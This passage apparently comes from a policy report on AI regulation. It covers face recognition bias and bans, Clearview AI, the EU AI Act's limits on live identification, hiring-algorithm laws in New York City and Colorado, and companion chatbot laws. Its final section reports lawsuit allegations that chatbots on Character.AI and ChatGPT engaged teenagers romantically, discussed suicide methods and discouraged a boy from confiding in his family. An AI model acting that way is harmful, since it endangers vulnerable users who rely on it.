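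Gender Shades does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes later experiments in which skin type alone had very little effect. It also treats guessing gender and recognising individuals as separate problems, each with its own research. Gender Shades was therefore only indirect evidence about police searches, although people often cited it in that debate.

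In a more direct test in July 2018, the ACLU used Amazon's program to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the program wrongly matched 28 of them. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended a higher one for police work. The objection was fair, but police departments could use the default too.

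The strongest evidence came in December 2019 from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 programs using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government collections. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. In one-to-many searches, false matches were most common for African American women. But some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate search programs showed no measurable racial difference in false matches. Large differences are therefore avoidable, probably through more varied training data.

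If the false match rate in the imaginary station were ten times higher for a group that made up a tenth of the crowd, that group would account for about 50 false alarms and everyone else for 45.

Facial recognition has become much more accurate overall. The best program NIST tested failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, and programs have continued to improve into 2026. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced top results in NIST's latest one-to-many test. A company's account of its own ranking is of limited value, but NIST publishes the scores. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also compares error rates by age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. These tests are less informative about accuracy on blurred pictures from a shop's camera, or in a police force that still runs an old program.

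### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States by March 2026. The first to become public was the arrest of Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his family in January 2020 over a watch theft. Porcha Woodruff, also in Detroit, was eight months pregnant when she spent 11 hours in custody over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant.

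The way police used the results was also part of the problem. A face search returns people who look like the suspect, so if police put one of them in a photo line-up, a witness may well choose the lookalike. In 2024 the city settled with Williams and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly followed one. The settlement addresses errors but still allows police to run face searches.

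The FTC also barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years, after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. The company had used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches were more common in shops serving mostly black and Asian areas.

### City bans and company pauses

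In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban face recognition by its own departments, including the police, when its Board of Supervisors voted eight to one for the measure. The ordinance's findings mentioned both racial injustice and constant government monitoring. A ban mainly addresses the concern about monitoring, because it stays in force even if the software improves.

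The ban was a single clause in a much broader ordinance that required departments to get the board's approval for any surveillance technology. The ACLU had been promoting model ordinances of this kind since 2016, and Oakland had already passed one. Campaigners therefore had a broad rule ready before the controversy over facial recognition added an outright ban to it.

The supervisors' ordinance covered verification as well as identification, so it applied to the iPhones that the city gave its staff, which could unlock by recognising their owners' faces. Later that year the board amended the ordinance to let employees keep such phones if they did not use the feature.

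About two dozen local governments, including Boston and Minneapolis, passed similar bans or limits. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

In June 2020, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling facial recognition to the police over a four-day period. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon began a one-year pause that it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. These limits had little practical effect, because most police forces bought from specialists such as NEC and IDEMIA, which continued to sell.

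### Why American rules stayed local

Congress never passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. Members of both parties criticised face recognition at House hearings in 2019. In June 2020 a group of Democrats introduced a bill that would have placed a moratorium on federal use and withheld some grants from states and cities without similar rules, but it never came to a vote.

City councils control their own police departments' purchases and can act by a simple majority. Congress cannot order local police to stop using a tool, so it must influence them mainly through funding. Federal agencies also use the technology themselves. Reformers were divided as well, because those who worried about errors could accept tests and training, while those who worried about surveillance wanted a ban. The division of powers probably best explains why the rules began locally, but it does not explain why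 Congress placed no limits on the FBI.

Several rules later became weaker. Virginia effectively banned local police from using face recognition in 2021 and replaced the ban a year later with an accuracy standard. The new law allows police to use a program if it finds the right person at least 98% of the time in NIST's tests and performs about equally well across demographic groups. New Orleans allowed searches for violent crimes in 2022, less than two years after banning them, and a California ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired in 2023. San Francisco's voters loosened the city's controls on police cameras and drones in 2024. Attitudes probably changed mainly because crime rose after 2020.

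Local bans were also easy to get around. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times. The next year it found that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years. City rules do not bind federal officers, and in 2025 immigration agents began identifying people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

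### Clearview AI and the Illinois act

In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that a small company, Clearview AI, had copied about three billion photographs from Facebook and other sites. Police officers could upload a picture of a stranger and see where else that face appeared online. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the system. Older police systems searched mugshots or driving licences, but Clearview's could identify almost anyone with a photograph online.

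The most effective legal constraint on Clearview in the United States was the Illinois biometric act of 2008. Legislators had been worried about fingerprints, but the act also covered facial recognition, which hardly anyone was using when it passed. The act requires private companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their biometric data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

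Facebook paid $650 million under the act over the feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs, and it shut the feature down in 2021. In 2022 Clearview settled an ACLU lawsuit under the same Illinois law and agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. It also agreed to keep the database from Illinois's state and local agencies, including the police, for five years.

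The act is about consent, so it does not fully address either complaint. It covers private companies but not government bodies, so an Illinois police force may run its own face searches. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan counted as a separate violation, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to an estimated $17 billion in damages for scanning its employees' fingerprints. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but only the state can sue under them.

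European regulators used the GDPR, which protects biometric data, against Clearview. Italy fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch regulator rejected the argument that other people's interest in fighting crime gave Clearview a legal basis for its database. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the fines have been difficult to collect.

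### The moratorium that the Commission dropped

The same month, a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI, its outline for a future law, leaked. The draft suggested banning public bodies and companies from using face recognition in public spaces for three to five years. The purpose, quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, was to develop "a sound methodology for assessing the impacts of this technology". TechRadar's *EU calls for five year ban on facial recognition* noted that the draft allowed exceptions for security projects and research.

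The Commission was never strongly committed to the idea. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation*, the same draft warned that a ban might hamper the technology and favoured focusing on GDPR enforcement. The final White Paper, published on 19 February 2020, did not mention a ban. Mayer Brown (2020) attributed the change to concerns that stakeholders raised after the leak. The White Paper classed remote identification as high-risk and called for a public debate on when, if ever, it could be justified. Italy adopted its own moratorium in December 2021, with an exception for police and prosecutors, and later extended it to the end of 2025.

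The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised legislation on AI in 2019, before the leak, so face recognition did not cause the AI Act as a whole. It did contribute to the Act's list of banned practices, which the White Paper lacked. Smuha and Yeung point out in *The European Union's AI Act* that the White Paper divided AI only into high-risk systems and everything else, and ignored advice from the Commission's expert group to take a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. The April 2021 proposal banned several practices, including live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions. The expert group had also asked for a ban on mass social scoring, so face recognition was one of at least two reasons for the list.

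The European Parliament wanted broader bans. In October 2021 it passed a non-binding resolution, by 377 votes to 248, that opposed automated recognition in public spaces and called for a ban on private face databases such as Clearview's. In its June 2023 negotiating position, it proposed banning live identification in public without exceptions. It also proposed banning the building of face databases by untargeted scraping, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and software that infers traits such as religion from biometric data. The scraping ban is the clearest example here of a controversy over one use of AI shaping broader regulation, since Parliament had named Clearview in 2021 and the ban covers what the company does.

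The member states wanted exceptions for the police, and the December 2023 deal restored most of them. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* named biometric surveillance and generative AI as obstacles in the talks.

Police use of biometrics probably took up more of the three days of final talks on the AI Act than any other subject, although the resulting ban occupies part of one of the Act's 113 articles. Nobody seems to have published the hours spent on each subject, but press reports at the time said negotiators settled most of the rules for general-purpose models in a first session that ran through the night, then argued mainly about law enforcement on the last day. Smuha and Yeung call live identification "a lightning-rod for controversy".

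### What the EU prohibits

The ban on live identification applies only when a system meets four conditions. It must identify people remotely, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. A phone that recognises its owner does not do this. The system must also work in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines say police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short artificial delay.

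Police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a person suspected or convicted of one of the serious crimes in the Act's Annex II, if the country punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

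The article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds several safeguards. The country must first pass a law that allows such use. The police force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, and it may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person it is specifically looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit its time, place and targets. In an emergency, police may start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. No decision that harms a person legally may be based on a match alone, and two trained people must separately confirm the match. National authorities must report each year on how such systems are used.

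These safeguards mostly concern surveillance, because they limit when and where police may search regardless of how accurate the software is. The Act deals with errors separately, by requiring accuracy and representative data for high-risk systems, which include remote identification.

The Act's ban on live identification covers only the use of a system, while its other prohibitions also cover putting one on the market. Companies may therefore still sell live identification systems in the EU. A shop that scans customers for its own purposes falls under the GDPR and the high-risk rules. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that searching recorded video after a crime is also classed as high-risk rather than prohibited. Smuha and Yeung object that the exceptions to the live identification ban let governments install suitable cameras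 everywhere and switch on identification when an exception applies, which they argue makes abuse easier. The scraping ban has no exceptions and also applies to private companies.

### How the ban has worked since 2025

The 2026 amendments left the biometric prohibitions in force but postponed the high-risk duties, so the EU's rules on accuracy do not yet apply. The amendments also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to check systems for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers need this kind of permission because they cannot compare error rates by race without knowing the race of the people in their test images.

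An early dispute over the EU's ban arose in Hungary, where parliament in March 2025 made it possible to prohibit Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, since attending a march is not one of the crimes listed in Annex II. Whether it did depended partly on whether the police system worked in real time or compared photographs afterwards.

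Italy has tested the exceptions. In July 2026 its parliament was considering a government decree to implement the Act, including rules on police use of face recognition. Sarda News' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said that face recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice, but declined to judge the Italian text. On the same day the Chamber of Deputies halted its vote after opposition criticism, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). The two main governing parties disagreed as well.

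The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. According to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026), both prosecutors and judges now have a role in authorising use, and police may not build databases from scraped images. After a crime, they may use face recognition only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. Cameras at stadiums and demonstrations may record, but the police must not analyse faces in the footage unless a crime occurs, and they must delete the images after seven days.

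Italy's limit on searches after a crime is stricter than the EU requires, because the AI Act would let police search recorded images for an unknown suspect. The Italian text changed after both a warning from the Commission and a week of quarrels inside the coalition, so the EU's influence is hard to separate from Italian politics. On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had begun to use live identification. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights is monitoring the effects on privacy.

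## Hiring software and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars and abandoned it because it marked women down. A team in Edinburgh had started the work in 2014. It trained 500 models, each for a particular kind of job or location, on CVs that the company had received over ten years. Most of those CVs came from men, and the models learned to give similar applicants higher ratings. They lowered the ratings of CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges.

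Amazon's engineers corrected these faults but could not be sure the models would not use other signs of a person's sex, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone. The software became the standard example of biased hiring, although nobody has identified an applicant who was denied a job because of it.

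The American company HireVue sold software that scored recorded interviews on candidates' words, voices and facial movements, and by 2019 more than 100 employers used it. That November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate, arguing that the scores were biased and that nobody could verify them. Even an unbiased score based on facial expressions is useless if those expressions have little to do with the job. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, because its own research had found that doing so added little predictive power beyond candidates' words.

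### The Illinois interview act

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act in May 2019, six months before EPIC's complaint, and the act took effect in January 2020. Employers must tell applicants before the interview that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. They must delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks.

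The act does not define AI or set a penalty, and an applicant who refuses has no right to another kind of interview. A 2021 amendment made employers report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they accept and reject, but only if they rely solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person. An employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter look at the scores. The word "solely" narrowed the EU's ban on predicting crime in a similar way.

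### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 went further. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city started enforcing the law in July 2023.

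The audit centres on the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. The auditor calculates it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool decides which of 600 applicants get an interview:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
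| White women | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.50 |

The tool selects 28% of men and 21% of women overall, a ratio of 0.75 for women. The ratio for black applicants as a whole is 0.72. The much lower ratio for black women appears only when sex and race are combined, a pattern also found in the Gender Shades study of face analysis.

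If a tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss disparities among the highest scores. An employer that interviews only the top-scoring 5% may reject nearly all women even if women and men score above the median equally often.

The impact ratio also differs from both tests in the COMPAS dispute because it does not measure whether the tool's choices were correct. A tool that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group. The audit could therefore have exposed a tool like Amazon's, but it would not have shown whether HireVue's facial scores had any value.

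Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the employer in the example could publish its 0.50 and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants could then cite that figure in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws, which gives employers a reason to conclude that the city's law does not cover them.

The city's rules make that conclusion easy to reach. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright, Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking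 the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and outsiders cannot see how the employer uses the scores. They called this "null compliance".

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller supports a less charitable explanation. The city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's hotline also sent 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. Enforcement that waits for complaints will miss most violations, because few applicants know that software rejected them.

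### Colorado's act of 2024

In 2021, Colorado passed a narrow law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. In May 2024, it became the first state to cover most important decisions about people with one law on *algorithmic discrimination*. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release from one of the sponsors, called the 2024 law the most far-reaching AI law in the country.

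Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavours people on a protected ground such as race, sex, age or disability. It covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one about education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

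Developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. If they met the act's specific requirements, a court would presume that they had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Developers had to give deployers documentation on the training data, the system's limits and the tests for bias. They also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

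Deployers had heavier duties. They had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change, and tell people about the AI before it influenced a decision. After an unfavourable decision, they had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

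No scandal in Colorado prompted the act, which has no legislative findings and mentions no controversy. Its text was close to that of a Connecticut bill by Senator James Maroney, who had led a group of legislators from many states. Much of the wording came from older laws. The notice of "principal reasons" uses the language of the federal rules on refusing credit, and the phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" comes from the GDPR's article on automated decisions. Both the Colorado act and the EU AI Act have an exception for a "narrow procedural task", and their exceptions for software that detects patterns in past decisions are almost identical.

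The Amazon story may have helped make the case for the act, but the text it borrowed links the act more firmly to credit and to European law. The drafters brought together several uses of AI, including hiring software.

### Objections and delays

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He worried about the burden on a young industry. He also objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this act regulated results whatever the intent. That is only partly true of American law, because the Supreme Court held in 1971 that a hiring test can violate the Civil Rights Act without any intent to discriminate, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. The Colorado act covered only differences that were already unlawful, and added a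 duty to look for them in advance and report them to the state.

Businesses objected to the cost of the assessments and to the vague term "substantial factor", which included anything that assisted a decision and could change its outcome. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, also warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" of rules would hold back the technology sector.

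A bill to narrow the act failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, talks broke down over how far developers should be liable when customers' use of their systems results in discrimination. Legislators agreed only to postpone the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the act. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act temporarily. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit probably added urgency, but legislators had been trying to change the act for two years, and the session due to end on 13 May was their last chance to do so before it took effect.

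Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws. All nine sponsors of the first were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024), while several Republican senators co-sponsored the second.

### The two acts compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repealed the 2024 act before it had applied. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
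| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Software that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | Dropped |
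| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public statement on high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Developers' documentation | Uses, limits, training data, tests for bias | Uses, limits, training data, instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Sent to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an unfavourable decision | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days: the decision, the software's role and how to ask for more |
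| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, except opinions, predictions and scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Companies with under 50 staff | Exempt from several duties on conditions | No exemption |
| Chance to correct a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

The new act imposes narrower duties but in one respect covers a broader range of technology. It applies to technology that "uses computation" to produce outputs such as scores, without depending on a definition of AI, so a simple hand-written formula could count. It excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, the kind of tool that had troubled New York City's task force on algorithms.

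Human review also has a stricter definition. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply accept the software's output. This addresses Bygrave's old worry about people who sign automated decisions without assessing them. But companies that handle many applications could cite the phrase "commercially reasonable" as grounds for refusing a review.

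The new text requires the notice after a refusal to describe the decision and the software's role, but it no longer expressly requires the reasons, which were the most useful part. A rejected tenant might therefore learn that a score had counted against her without learning why it was low.

The act dropped legal services but still covers the other seven of its original eight fields, with large exceptions. Insurers subject to the 2021 insurance law count as compliant. Hospitals and other bodies under the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, and lenders can use their federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements. These exceptions do not apply when an insurer or hospital hires staff, so hiring is among the uses with the fewest exemptions.

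The 2026 act also deals with the dispute over liability that had blocked reform in 2025. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court must divide the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended. The act voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) thinks companies should review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

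People can still sue only under older laws, but those laws sometimes allow claims against software vendors. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a job applicant whom many employers had rejected, pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. Weiser's office published a first draft in August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

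The main dispute is over when software "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, the state presumes that it did if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair for individual cases, but companies can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which only they have. Without a presumption like this, employers in Colorado would probably decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them, as employers in New York City have done.

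The draft would also require companies to name the sources of their data, including specific data brokers, and to disclose the score to a person who asks for their data. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories, and warns that people could use the scores to work out how a model operates. It also asks for confirmation that the act doesn't cover fixed "if-then" rules. That exclusion would remove many of the simple systems that the broad definition brought in.

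Business groups asked at the hearing for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber proposes at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office has kept the January date but says it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations." EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

### xAI's lawsuit

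In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the 2024 act would violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to conform their speech to the state's views. It also argued that the act violated equal protection because its definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by race to avoid liability.

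The new act contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exemption, so most of these arguments no longer apply. xAI could still argue that the required notices and documentation are compelled speech, but that claim is weaker because American law already requires many factual disclosures from businesses.

The case still matters because of a court order that both sides requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the adoption of final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, and the order expressly covers a replacement act. Nobody else can enforce the new law, so companies can ignore it for at least its first weeks without risking a penalty under it. The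 docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that xAI had not filed its request by mid-November.

### Similar bills in other states

No other state enacted a law as broad as Colorado's 2024 act. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in early 2025. Texas considered a comparable bill but in June 2025 passed a much lighter one, which prohibits AI built or used with the intent to discriminate and states that unequal results alone do not prove intent. The Connecticut bill that had served as a model for Colorado's act failed in 2024 and 2025 after the governor opposed it. Connecticut passed a different law in 2026. Since 1 October, employers there have had to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

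Illinois kept its focus on hiring and employment. In 2024 it amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The amendment, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower than Colorado's law, but it shares the feature Polis had objected to, which is that it applies whether or not the discrimination is intended.

California's privacy regulator adopted a broad rule, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares with Colorado's new act. Both take effect on the same day. California's rule covers only larger businesses and data traders, and only tools that replace human decision-making, whereas Colorado's act covers tools that merely assist a decision. But Californians generally get the right to opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. A broad bill on automated decisions failed in California's legislature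 in 2024, even after its sponsors cut it back to employment.

### Did the broad law fail, or was it refined?

One reading is that Colorado went too far in extending a controversy over hiring to other uses of AI. Supporters of this view can point out that the 2024 act never took effect, that banks, hospitals, landlords and technology companies united against it, and that Illinois succeeded with a law limited to employment. An impact assessment for hiring can build on decades of law about selection rates, but unlawful discrimination is harder to define in, say, medical recommendations, where patients' needs differ.

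But the 2026 act kept most of the law's breadth, covering seven of the eight fields and adding decisions on pay. It dropped the duty to find and prevent discrimination, the part closest to the Amazon controversy. The failure in California and weak compliance in New York City also suggest that a narrow scope does not guarantee success. Opponents in Colorado objected at least as much to liability as to the number of uses covered.

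PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues instead that the revised law moved the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The revision does have advantages, since it won support from both parties, gives developers and deployers clearer responsibilities, and lets a small company comply without an annual assessment. Nobody has had to follow it yet, so whether it works is unknown.

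The description of outcomes is less convincing, because the 2024 act, not the new one, required companies to examine whether their systems produced discriminatory results. Under the new act, a woman rejected by a tool like Amazon's would learn that software had played a part in the decision. She could correct errors in her data, though not the score, and could ask for a human review. She would have no way of knowing that the tool also marked down other women, and the act would not require any company to check.

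## Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes

The hiring tools at issue in Colorado each did one job, but the products behind the latest disputes often run on general-purpose models. The same model can help with homework or write code, and can also encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts or turn a photograph of a stranger into a fake nude. Legislators can try to prevent these harms by regulating the app, the person who misuses it or the underlying model.

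### The lawsuits over two teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots playing invented characters. His favourite played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and their chats were often romantic or sexual. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She alleged that the service was a defective product, designed to make children dependent on it, and that nobody had warned parents.

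Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground and let most of the claims proceed, including the product liability claims. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had caused the death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. In August, his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from talking to his family. They also alleged that the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the chatbot had pointed him to help more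 than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

A law limited to companion apps such as Character.AI could miss ChatGPT, which is a general assistant. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry that covered both kinds of chatbot. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Garcia testified to the Senate that month, as did Raine's father. The law firm ZwillGen saw a bipartisan consensus emerging on chatbots that children can use.

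### What California and Colorado require of operators

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Raine lawsuit was filed shortly before the final votes, so it may have helped the bill pass but cannot be why it was introduced. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Polis signed Colorado's HB 26-1263 on 29 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the state's revised act on automated decisions.

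The duties below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | All users, with further disclosures to minors |
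| Suicide and self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol that refers users to crisis services | Keep a protocol for responding to such messages |
| Finding out a user's age | No duty | Estimate it by reasonable methods |
| Breaks | Remind known minors at least every three hours | Not in the summary |
| Sexual content for minors | Reasonable measures to prevent images and direct encouragement | Technically feasible measures to prevent it, and a protocol for ending chats about sex with a minor |
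| Emotional dependence | No rule | Prevent statements to minors that simulate it, and offer them no rewards for engagement |
| Parents | Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Provide tools for privacy and account settings |
| Professional advice | No rule | Never present output as equivalent to a licensed professional's |
| Yearly report | Crisis referrals and protocols, to the state's suicide prevention office from July 2027 | The protocol, to the attorney general |

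California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol before the chatbots can talk to anyone, including adults. Most of the law's other protections apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, and the law gives operators no reason to find out. Colorado's law avoids this problem, but it requires companies to estimate the age of everyone who uses the service.

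It is unclear whether the Californian law covers general assistants. It defines a companion chatbot as AI that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The word "capable" favours a broad reading, because an assistant that remembers past chats may qualify even if its maker never meant it to be a companion. The law exempts bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but people use ChatGPT for much more. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the definition might also cover chatbots on company websites. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty, particularly for general-purpose products.

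Colorado's definition fits a general assistant more easily. It covers AI that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation", whether or not a relationship develops. A company could argue that its assistant primarily completes tasks, but that would be hard to defend for a product whose interface is a conversation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* narrowed the bill by exempting features built into other software if they were not designed for emotional companionship. The exemption does not apply to features of social media platforms.

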